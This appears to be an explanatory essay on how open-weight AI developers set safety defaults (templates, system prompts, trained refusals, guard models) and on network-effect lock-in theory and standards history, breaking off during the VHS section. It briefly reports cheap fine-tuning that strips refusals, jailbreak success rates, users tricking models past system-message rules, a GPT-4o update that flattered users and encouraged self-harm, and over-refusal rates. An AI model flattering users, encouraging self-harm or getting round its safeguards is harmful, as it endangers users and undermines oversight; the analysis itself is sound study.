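# How competition among open-weight AI models sets default safety behaviour

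## Open-weight models and where their safety defaults sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the DeepSeek models. OpenAI released two open-weight models, named gpt-oss, in August 2025. The term "open-weight" implies less openness than "open-source". Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training code and data, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

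These developers compete mostly to get other people to build on their releases, rather than on the price of a download. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing Llama as an ecosystem that gets better as more people use it. It also cites a leaked memo in which Google developers urged their company to own the ecosystem by letting open source work for it.

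Each release also comes with safety defaults, the safety-relevant behaviour a user or developer gets without changing any setting. Some defaults are in the weights, some are in a small text file alongside them, and others run on a server that the downloader never uses. Whether a default becomes locked in, and who ends up choosing it for everyone else, depends a good deal on where it sits.

### Where refusals come from

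A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. According to Linåker and colleagues, this stage can include training on curated pairs of instructions and responses, training on human preferences, and safety measures to reduce harmful outputs.

Models learn to refuse requests mainly during post-training. OpenAI used this stage to teach its gpt-oss models to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the models as following the company's safety policies by default. A developer's training can still result in over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, or harmful compliance, where it answers harmful requests with unsafe content.

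After release, anyone can make a derivative of the model by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning), compressing it, or training a smaller model on its outputs (distillation). Someone who fine-tunes a post-trained model starts with the refusals it already has. Chae and colleagues read the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other systems influenced their models. A downstream developer therefore often cannot tell whether a model's refusal style came from an earlier system.

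### One request, from message to answer

Suppose someone asks a health app that runs on an open-weight model how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and what happens above that amount. The person asking might be a nurse, a worried parent, or someone thinking about suicide.

The app sends the user's sentence to the runtime, the program that loads and runs the weights, in a list of messages. Each message has a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, or "assistant" for the model. The runtime turns the list into a single string of text and markers, following a rule called the chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation shows two models built from the same base, Mistral-7B, where one uses a pair of markers around each user message and the other uses a label for each speaker. According to the documentation, such models perform drastically worse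 with the wrong markers.

Whoever did the post-training normally chose the template, since the model learned to read conversations in that form. Runtimes handle templates differently. vLLM, which is common on servers, looks for a template in the model's files and rejects chat requests if it finds none, though the operator can substitute another with one setting. Ollama, which many people use on their own computers, gives an imported model a default template that passes on the user's words without any markers. According to Ollama's documentation, this suits text completion but omits markers that chat models need. A runtime's maintainers sometimes recommend their own template over the model developer's, as the vLLM project's guide for Google's Gemma 4 does for reasoning and tool use. In a forum thread, *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user reported that vLLM's template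 made the model's reasoning disappear during tool calls, and that removing the option that selected it fixed the problem.

The system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, comes next. If the app supplies none, the template may insert a default. Qwen2.5's default, reproduced in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, was "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." It contains nothing about medicine. The app's developer can replace it with a prompt that does, such as one telling the model to give the limits on the package leaflet and to mention a crisis line if the user seems distressed. In Ollama, this takes one line of a short text file, as its *Modelfile Reference* shows.

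A system prompt works only as far as the model has learned to follow it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, so that a hosting company and an app developer can each set limits at their own level. The model sometimes fails to follow this ranking. In OpenAI's tests, users tried to trick the models into producing a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger model resisted in 91% of cases and the smaller one in 79%.

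The weights then generate the reply piece by piece, with no separate switch for refusing. The model might give the figure, give it with a warning, ask who the medicine is for, or decline, depending on its post-training and all the text in front of it. Changing this layer means more training, which can be very cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts an experiment in which ten adversarial training examples compromised a model's safety training, at a cost of under $0.20 through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Adjusting refusals precisely rather than breaking them, say to allow dose questions while still catching signs of suicidal intent, takes suitable examples and some way to test the result. Small changes also carry little legal burden, because under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines only a significant modification gives the modifier the duties of a model provider.

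Last, a guard model may check the exchange. This is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, so that the app or the host can block the unsafe ones. Most guard models use a fixed list of harm categories. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that this list is hard to change because a traditional classifier learns its policy from thousands of labelled examples, and a new policy usually means retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard instead applies whatever policy the developer writes.

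If the health app rents its model from a cloud company, the company may have chosen the guard. By default, Microsoft screens the prompts and responses of the text models it hosts for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks at "medium" severity. The severity scale in Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* rates self-harm terms in a medical context as safe, so the nurse's question should pass, though it might be blocked if it appeared next to a stated wish to die. Customers can turn the filter off for models on Microsoft's pay-per-use endpoints. The filter is also off if the app reaches the model through a programming interface other than the one Microsoft built it into, unless the developer adds it separately.

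| Layer | Who usually sets the default | Who can change it | Cost of one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Model developer or fine-tuner; sometimes the runtime's maintainers | Whoever runs the model | One setting or a short text file; worse output if the new template does not match the training |
| Default system prompt | Model developer or hosting company | Application developer; anyone who runs the model | A few sentences of text |
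| Answer or refusal in the weights | Model developer; for a derivative, also the fine-tuner | Anyone with the weights and some training data | Under a dollar to break refusals; more to move them precisely and test the result |
| Guard model on a rented model | Hosting company | The customer, where the host allows it | A toggle, in Microsoft's case |
| Guard model on a self-hosted copy | Nobody, until the application developer adds one | Application developer | Running a second model and choosing its rules |

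The third column does not include ordinary users of the health app, who can only reword the question. Changing the setting is easy only for people who run models and know that it exists.

### Why a developer's own filters stay behind

A company that serves its own model over the internet can add its own checks between the user and the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes one such system. After each turn, the official service compares the user's query with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and eleven safety standards to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and may retract the exchange based on the result. The standards cover harmful medical advice and the encouragement of self-harm, so a question about overdose could plausibly be reviewed.

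Someone who downloads R1 gets only its parameters, without this machinery. DeepSeek measured the difference on 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of risk, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the responses. A response counted as "safe" if it was relevant and included suitable cautions, and as "rejected" if it was a bare refusal or the filter blocked it.

| R1's responses | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe (the remainder) |
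|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| With the service's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |

The filter on DeepSeek's official R1 service removed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers. It also blocked some safe ones, lowering the safe share by five percentage points. Under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, 85.9% of responses were unsafe without the filter and 4.3% with it. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, on questions it wrote to probe risks, so they don't measure how often the service wrongly refuses ordinary medical questions. They do show that "DeepSeek-R1" has two different safety defaults, one with the filter and one without, so a researcher who tests the official service learns little about how a downloaded copy behaves.

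A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider this valuable but note that anyone with the model can trivially disable the filter. DeepSeek published its review instructions in full and advises people who deploy R1 to build something similar. OpenAI likewise tells businesses that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections of its own service. OpenAI does not receive the data that people send to self-hosted copies, so it could hardly supply those protections itself.

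Corrections to open-weight models have the same trouble reaching users. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not recall and which was then being downloaded more than three million times a month. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, observed in 2024 that developers who release weights cannot withdraw access or moderate use.

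### Spread, persistence and effect

Claims that a few developers set safety behaviour for everyone tend to conflate three questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

A de facto standard is a convention that prevails through adoption, with no formal body or law behind it. OpenAI's format for chat requests is an example. The runtime llama.cpp, which has no tie to OpenAI, offers request routes compatible with that format, so software written for one works with the other. Adoption counts and code records can show whether a convention has spread. But a shared format determines very little about content, since two apps can use identical markers and put opposite instructions about medicine between them.

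To show that a convention is locked in, we need evidence that a better alternative exists and that the difficulty of switching keeps people from adopting it. Popularity alone isn't enough, because people may keep a convention simply because it still suits them. Qwen's default system prompt is a small counterexample to lock-in, since its developer dropped it in the next generation. The low costs in the first table also count against lock-in for a single operator, though they leave out what it takes to change many models and tools at once. Old copies of gpt-oss remain on private machines because nobody can recall them, but that isn't lock-in if their owners are free to switch.

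Does it change safety behaviour? A format could spread everywhere, last for decades and make no difference to what happens with the dose question. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested the system-prompt layer directly. They gave 13 models, ten of them open-weight, the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, and separated two things that a refusal rate mixes up. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests it refuses, and let z convert each share into units of the normal distribution. Then

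d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, while a lower c means only that it refuses more readily. The models differed greatly in d′, but system prompts changed it little. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. For a model with d′ fixed at 2.3, which is within the reported range, the formulas give refusal rates of about 80% for unsafe requests and 7% for safe ones when c is 0.30, and about 72% and 4% when c is 0.55.

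A sentence or two of inherited text can change whether a model answers or refuses, at least when someone wrote it for that purpose. Qwen's old greeting wasn't written for that purpose, and the experiment gives no reason to think it mattered. Counting refusals also misses some changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts also shifted models towards other responses, such as asking a clarifying question or offering limited safe help, and they note that standard tests often score a clarifying question as a refusal. On such a test, a health app that began asking "is this for you, and how are you feeling?" before giving a dose could appear to have stopped answering.

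## What economic theory predicts about lock-in

Thousands of developers can stay with a chat format that most of them would give up if the others did too, even though a single operator can change a chat template with one setting. Economists explain this with network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or compatible products. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of this gain. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, a popular computer attracts more software, and more garages know how to repair a popular car. A chat format is more like the computer and the car than the telephone. Apps don't need to exchange messages with each other to benefit from a popular format, because the benefit comes from the software that supports it and the people who have already run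 into its bugs.

### A worked example

Suppose developers choose between two formats, and each developer's payoff is the format's own quality plus 10 times the share of developers who use it. Format A has quality 0 and a share of 0.7. Format B has quality 3 and a share of 0.3. A newcomer gets 7 from A and 3 + 3 = 6 from B, so the newcomer picks A. Yet developers would be better off if they all used B, because each would get 13 instead of the 10 they would get if they all used A. Newcomers keep choosing A as long as its share is above 65%.

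Now add a converter, a technology that lets users of one format benefit from the other's network. Let c be the fraction of the other network's benefit that gets through. Then

payoff of A = 0 + 10 × (0.7 + 0.3c)  and  payoff of B = 3 + 10 × (0.3 + 0.7c).

| Benefit that gets through (c) | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Newcomer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | A |
| A quarter | 7.75 | 7.75 | Either |
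| Half | 8.5 | 9.5 | B |
| All | 10 | 13 | B |

The converter works equally well in both directions, but it helps B more, because B's users gain access to the larger network. If c is above 0.7, the newcomer picks B even when everyone else uses A.

Developers who already use A also face a switching cost. With the half-strength converter, they gain 1 by moving to B, so they move only if the switching cost is less than 1. If everyone uses A, there is no converter, and the switching cost is 2, developers can be locked in. Each would gain 3 if they all moved together, which is more than the switching cost, but a developer who moved alone would drop from 10 to 3 and bear the switching cost as well. If the switching cost were 5, staying with A would be the right choice for the group, so the survival of the worse format would not be a failure.

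Economists disagree about how often real markets get stuck this way. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) review the dispute in *Four Paths to Compatibility*. They find that economic logic allows markets to settle on an inferior standard, and they cite Liebowitz and Margolis, who argue instead that markets typically adopt the best available technology as long as its benefits exceed the cost of switching. Resolving the dispute would require something like a natural experiment that randomly gave early leads to technologies of clearly different quality, and such experiments are hard to find.

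### Expectations and accidents

The newcomer in the example looks only at current shares. Katz and Shapiro's buyers look ahead. A buyer who values a product at r in itself, expects its network to reach size y and faces a price p gets

r + v(y) − p,

where v, the value of the network, rises with y but flattens out. Firms decide how much to sell, taking these expectations as given, and in equilibrium the expectations come true.

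Several outcomes can meet that condition. Let M be the most that any buyer would pay for the product if it had no network. If rival products are incompatible, an outcome with only one seller exists whenever v(M) is at least M, meaning that network benefits are large compared with the product's basic value. A rival with an equally good product then sells nothing because nobody expects it to have users. With the same costs and tastes, there is also an outcome in which all the firms sell equal amounts. If the products are fully compatible, this equal outcome is the only one possible.

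A developer therefore benefits when people expect it to win, which is one reason to treat its talk of an "ecosystem" as a competitive move as well as a description. Open-weight developers have fewer ways to create that expectation than the firms Katz and Shapiro describe, because they can't cut a price that is already zero. They can offer a better model, a looser licence or more publicity.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled how a market ends up in one outcome and not another. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half are of type R, who naturally prefer technology A, and half are of type S, who prefer B. Each adopter's return also depends on n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub>, the numbers who have already chosen each technology:

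| | Return from A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a<sub>R</sub> + r·n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>R</sub> + r·n<sub>B</sub> |
| Type S | a<sub>S</sub> + s·n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>S</sub> + s·n<sub>B</sub> |

While A and B have similar numbers of adopters, everyone chooses the technology they naturally prefer, and each choice is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. But type S switches to A once A's lead exceeds (b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>)/s, and type R switches to B once B's lead exceeds (a<sub>R</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>)/r. From then on, both types choose the same technology and its lead only grows.

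If S-types switch to A once it is 10 adopters ahead, and R-types switch to B once it is 30 ahead, the standard formula for such coin-toss walks gives A a 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, chance of winning. The contest takes 300 adopters on average to settle. Someone who knew everybody's tastes could calculate these odds but couldn't predict the winner. Arthur also showed that the winner need not be the better technology, and that once the market has tipped, a small subsidy to the loser has no effect, while a large one can drive out the winner. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in more likely.

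Two of Arthur's assumptions matter a lot for open-weight models. One is that returns keep rising with adoption. He found that if they level off, both technologies can survive. A chat format probably gains a lot from the first few runtimes that support it and very little from the ten-thousandth app. The other assumption is that each adopter chooses once and keeps that choice. This fits someone who installs a fine-tuned model and never updates it. App makers who try each new release choose repeatedly, and for them Arthur's model yields lock-in only if we also assume that switching takes money or effort.

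### Leaving an old format

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Farrell and Saloner asked whether an industry could get trapped in an inferior standard when a better one was available. They found that it can't if all firms have the same preferences and know it, because the first firm can work out that the others will follow and so goes ahead. If firms are unsure what the others want, all of them may wait even when all would prefer to switch, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. That kind of inertia is fairly easy to remedy, since firms that agree mostly need to find out that they do. Maintainers of open-source runtimes discuss their plans in public, so this inertia should be a smaller problem for chat formats than it was for manufacturers that kept their plans secret.

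Farrell and Saloner's second paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), concerns an obstacle to switching that talking doesn't remove. When users must move gradually, the early ones bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible, so everyone would like somebody else to go first. In the worked example, if everyone starts on A and moves to B one at a time, each person on B is worse off than those still on A until B's share reaches 35%.

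A new standard can also spread too fast, a failure called excess momentum. Newcomers who choose B don't consider the people they leave behind. Once 70% have moved, anyone still on A gets 3 instead of the original 10. In AI, the people left behind could be the owners of old fine-tuned models when runtimes stop testing the old format. Rapid change in chat formats therefore doesn't show that the market is working well.

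### When converters help

David and Bunn used the term "gateway technologies" for devices that connect otherwise isolated parts of a system. In *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, Berg (1988) recounts their main case, the rotary converter, which converted between direct and alternating current. It was technically neutral but helped alternating current to win, much as the neutral converter in the table helps B. Gottinger, in a chapter on technology adoption in networks, adds that adapters can sometimes prevent lock-in. In the worked example, a converter does so when it passes on more than 70% of the other network's benefit.

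Whether anyone builds a converter depends on who gains from it. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility and firms with small ones tend to favour it. A large firm can block a common standard, which needs the agreement of every firm that joins, but an adapter needs only one willing firm. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of switching costs and network effects concludes that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, because competition between incompatible products can be more profitable even when it is inefficient, especially for dominant firms. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) are more hopeful. In their model, firms of similar size choose compatibility if network effects are not too strong, and a firm that falls behind cuts its prices until the sizes are close enough for both to want compatibility again. Developers who already charge nothing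 for their weights can't cut prices, though a looser licence might have some of the same effect.

Open-weight developers also have little power to block a converter. *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) found that the sole supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly. The supplier of a downloadable model can hardly do this, because the template is readable text and anyone may write software around it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has much more control.

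Farrell and Saloner also found that converters can make matters worse. Continuing with the same numbers, suppose everyone uses A and gets 10, but 30% of users like B better by 6 points. Without a converter they stay, since even if they all left together each would get only 6 + 3 = 9. With a half-strength converter, someone who leaves alone gets 6 + 5 = 11, so the 30% leave. They end up with 12.5 each, but the remaining 70% fall to 8.5 because the converter only partly makes up for the users they lost, and the average drops from 10 to 9.7.

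Converters can also fail for technical reasons. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of device drivers, which translate between an operating system and hardware such as a printer, and are widely believed to be the most common cause of system failures. Plain conversation is easy to translate between formats. Tool calls and hidden reasoning are harder, as in the case of the user whose Gemma 4 model stopped reasoning during tool calls.

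People can also do without a converter by using several systems at once, which economists call multi-homing. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models through one interface, makes this easy. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, cites a report that Chinese open-weight models grew from 4.5% of enterprise usage on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. Businesses that felt bound to one model family would not have switched that fast. But customers of a routing service have chosen to make switching easy, so the figure is weak evidence about a hospital that runs a fine-tuned model on its own machines.

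### Why developers give models away

A company that spends heavily on a model and then gives it away must expect to earn something elsewhere, and that expected return affects which defaults it cares about.

*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) argues that programmers write software without pay partly because good public work earns them a reputation among other programmers and future employers. This explanation fits people who publish derivative models, since one person can fine-tune a model and put their name on it. It fits the original developers less well, because training a large model costs too much for volunteers. A young company may still release weights to impress investors and recruits.

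Lerner and Tirole's account of companies is more useful here. A firm may give away one product to sell more of another that people use with it, known as a complement. Let m be the profit on each extra unit of the complement, ΔQ the number of extra units that the release brings in, and R the profit the firm could have made by selling the model. Once the firm has paid for training, release pays if

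m × ΔQ > R.

Firms that trail the market leader have the most reason to release, because they would earn little from selling their model anyway.

RedMonk's analysis of the market fits this well. NVIDIA sells chips, IBM sells consulting and software, and Alibaba and Google use models to attract cloud customers. Google and Meta can also pay for models out of advertising profits. This is RedMonk's interpretation of the companies' motives rather than their own account. IBM and Google are also RedMonk customers.

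In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 letter arguing for the open release of models, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business model. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, drew the opposite conclusion in 2025: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon also sells a complement to models, but it can rent out computers to run models that other companies have paid for, so selling a complement is evidently not enough to make a company give its own models away.

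Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. According to RedMonk, Meta followed the open-weight Llama with the closed Muse Spark, then promised to release its weights but had not done so by September 2026. Moonshot put a more restrictive licence on Kimi K3 than on K2. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter size of the previously closed Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but put commercial restrictions on the much larger version. The inequality can explain all these decisions, since R rises when a model becomes good enough to sell. But a firm that gave away early models to lock in users might also tighten its terms when it wanted to profit from those users. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether users could leave when the terms changed, and the OpenRouter figures suggest that many could.

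A third motive is influence over interfaces. Farrell and Simcoe observe that firms like to standardise the parts that complement their own technology, and to leave room for differences where they have a technical edge. They cite Xerox researchers who gave away the Ethernet networking protocol through a standards body. Developers of open-weight models also express this motive. In his letter, Zuckerberg complained that Apple had limited what Meta could build on Apple's platforms. His letter and the leaked Google memo are both about control of the platform, not about what a model should refuse.

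The corporate response to a possible US ban on Chinese models doesn't separate these motives. When US officials floated the ban in July 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies signed it within about a week. They included Dell, IBM and Microsoft, which sell complements, but also OpenAI, which earns much of its money from closed models.

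These motives give a developer little reason to spread a particular set of refusals. A chip maker wants people to run more models, regardless of what those models refuse to do. A company that wants influence over interfaces cares more about the format of a request than about the answer. Governments might be an exception, since a state may well care about content. RedMonk describes Chinese state support for open-weight developers, including an $8 billion investment fund. Most companies, though, treat safety defaults as an expense of releasing a model or as protection for the brand, and don't aim to make them universal.

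### Racing and caution

Even if no one is trying to standardise refusals, competition could push everyone's safety down. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the best-known model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams.

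Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth less than s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader sets s to Δ/e, or chooses full safety if its lead is at least e. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.1 gives 0.2. In this model, extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can better information about everyone's capabilities.

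Open weights seem likely to shrink leads, because rivals can study and build on whatever a developer releases. Distillation shrinks them too. In this model of a race, a smaller lead means less safety. But the model describes a single race with one prize, while open-weight developers release repeatedly, so one that falls behind can later take the lead. Teaching an AI model to refuse dangerous requests also doesn't delay a release much compared with the rest of training. The trade-off between speed and safety is sharper when a developer decides how long to test a model or whether to publish its weights.

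Buyers can also reward caution. Let G be the profit from customers whom a stricter default attracts, and U the profit from users it drives away. Let Δp be the reduction in the chance of a costly incident, and L the developer's share of that cost, through lawsuits or damage to its name. The developer gains from the stricter default if

G + Δp × L > U.

A bank choosing a model for customer service wants to avoid one that gives out instructions for fraud, because it would have to explain the failure to its regulator. IBM sells services to companies like this alongside its Granite models, so G and L are probably large for IBM. Both may be close to zero for a small laboratory with no business customers.

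Some buyers want fewer built-in limits. In a 2026 essay, the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how closed laboratories are moving more of a product's behaviour out of editable layers and into the weights, which makes the product more dependable for ordinary users. The developer Drew Breunig prefers the Chinese open-weight models GLM and Kimi because they follow his instructions better inside his software. RedMonk reports that when Hugging Face came under attack, guardrails stopped the leading closed models from helping with its defence, so it turned to GLM. These are only two cases, both involving experts, but each buyer chose a model partly because it was less constrained.

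Releasing the weights makes every term in the inequality smaller. Cautious businesses can add their own guard model, so they have less need for a strict default. Users who dislike refusals can remove them for very little money, so a strict default drives fewer of them away. The developer's share of liability is harder to establish once other people have modified and deployed the model. Competition should therefore put less pressure on an open-weight model than on a hosted service to refuse either more or less. The developer's convictions, its government and the habits of its staff can then have more influence on the default.

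### Four predictions

**Chat formats** have real network effects and very good converters. The list of messages that apps send should become a stable common format because so much software depends on it. The templates underneath should keep changing from one model family to the next, since runtimes can translate the list into each of them. It would count against this prediction if a developer kept a template it considered worse because too many tools relied on it, or if a strong model failed to find users because of an unusual template even after the main runtimes supported it.

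Refusals trained into a model's weights should have almost no network effect, because a health app works no better when other apps refuse the same questions. Refusals can still spread through fine-tuning and distillation, so a model's refusals should resemble those of the models it came from, and should change when its maker moves to a different base. Independently trained models shouldn't drift towards the market leader's refusals after it becomes popular. If they do, the prediction fails, but a test would have to rule out distillation, shared training data and new laws, any of which could cause the same drift without lock-in.

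Guard models are easier to compare when they share a hazard taxonomy, or list of harm categories, because people can run the same tests on them. Labels can't always be translated between different lists. If one guard has a single "self-harm" category and another separates requests for information from statements of intent, the broader label doesn't show which of the two applies. Economic theory therefore predicts that category lists will grow more alike over time. It doesn't predict the same for the threshold at which a guard blocks a request, since a children's game and a hospital need different thresholds and gain nothing from sharing one. The first prediction would be wrong if popular guards kept incompatible lists for years after a common one became available, and the second would be wrong if guards with the same list also converged on the same borderline decisions.

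A **release threshold** is the level of risk at which a developer withholds its model's weights. Racing, unlike compatibility, gives a developer a reason to match a rival's threshold. If a competitor publishes a model of similar ability, a developer that withholds its own prevents less harm and loses more business. The racing account therefore predicts that developers will accept more risk when their lead is small, and will relax their limits after a rival releases a model. If they kept to a published limit under that pressure, with no law requiring it, the racing account would be wrong, and customers or reputation would be a better explanation.

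The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights isn't enough to test the racing account, because a company may hold its weights back to protect its sales. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all. It attributes recent delays mostly to commercial motives, including the fear of distillation. Testing the account also requires finding out what the developer was checking while it waited and whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

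## What earlier standards contests show

Keyboards, video recorders and computer networks all went through contests between rival conventions that are now over, so we can check what decided them. We can use QWERTY to test whether a convention can outlast its original purpose, VHS and Betamax to test how much an early lead is worth, and the internet's protocols to test whether official backing can beat free software. Chat templates are similar technical conventions, but refusals and harm categories also carry a norm, a rule about how somebody ought to behave. They are better compared with Do Not Track, robots.txt and PICS, web conventions that tried to protect privacy, website owners and children respectively.

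Famous cases can't show how common lock-in is, because historians seldom write about standards that changed without trouble. David (1985) conceded in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that his story didn't establish how much of the world is locked in like this.

### QWERTY

The printer Christopher Latham Sholes and his backer James Densmore had worked out most of the QWERTY layout by 1873, when the arms maker Remington took over production of their typewriter. Each key swung a metal bar up towards the paper, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the layout solved this problem very well. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, they count only 146 times when letters on neighbouring QWERTY bars follow each other. The layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s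 would have produced 2,358 on the same machine.

By the 1890s typewriter makers had other ways to prevent jams, yet they were converging on QWERTY. David argues that this happened because people had begun to learn touch typing, and the first touch typists learned on Remington's keyboard. Employers then bought machines that suited the available typists, and new typists learned the layout they expected to find at work. Manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists couldn't easily retrain. This process began with a tiny lead, since according to David there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

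David also made the stronger claim that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a wartime US Navy experiment, which appeared to show that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They eventually found a copy of the Navy report with a Dvorak advocacy group. Their Reason article, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes that trial and several later ones.

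| Trial | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak; 18 given more QWERTY training | Dvorak group rose 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute; QWERTY group rose 28%, from 29 |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak; 10 matched QWERTY typists joined later | Dvorak group needed over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain its old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group |
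| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than before, after 104 hours |

The Navy trial was badly flawed. Dvorak ran it and owned the patent on the keyboard. The report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first typing test to the last, but measured the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four, which hid some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Undoing it would raise that gain to around 50%, still less than the Dvorak group's 75%. But the report omits how the typists were chosen and whether the two groups had similar ability, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about the keyboards.

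The 1956 trial was small but had better controls. It tested whether it pays an employer to retrain people who already type, so it couldn't show which layout a beginner should learn. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, points out that studies Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%.

Suppose Dvorak is really 5% faster than QWERTY and retraining takes 100 hours. A typist would need about 2,100 hours of work to save that much time, which is roughly a year in a typing pool, or eight years at an hour each working day. Most existing typists would be right not to switch. Beginners would get the 5% without retraining, yet they learn QWERTY too. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) offers a plausible reason: the inconvenience of being different recurs. It describes someone who considered carrying a Dvorak keyboard around but gave up when he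 realised he would have to load drivers onto every Windows machine he used.

Computers can now switch keyboard layouts in software, but few people do. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak has little to offer. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, regards this argument as circular, because a switch that doesn't pay for one firm today might still have been the better choice for everyone. He is right about the logic, but evidence that the loss was large is still missing. The original claim holds up only in part. QWERTY outlived its engineering purpose because people had invested in learning it, but nobody has shown that the world would gain much by changing.

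David's later paper also sets a more modest test for whether a convention depends on its history. Several stable outcomes must have been possible, and the reason one of them prevailed must have had little to do with what we now care about. A safety default could pass this test if a developer chose some wording for convenience and thousands of others copied it. Its origin would then be worth knowing, though the default wouldn't be bad for that reason.

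### VHS and Betamax

Sony put its Betamax recorder on sale in 1975, about eighteen months before the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) launched the incompatible VHS. Beta accounted for 58% of the machines made in the two formats up to the end of 1977, according to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992). This early lead was not enough to stop VHS from winning.

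| Year | Beta machines made | Beta share | VHS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 61% | 39% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 40% | 60% |
| 1980 | 1,489,000 | 34% | 66% |
| 1982 | 3,717,000 | 28% | 72% |
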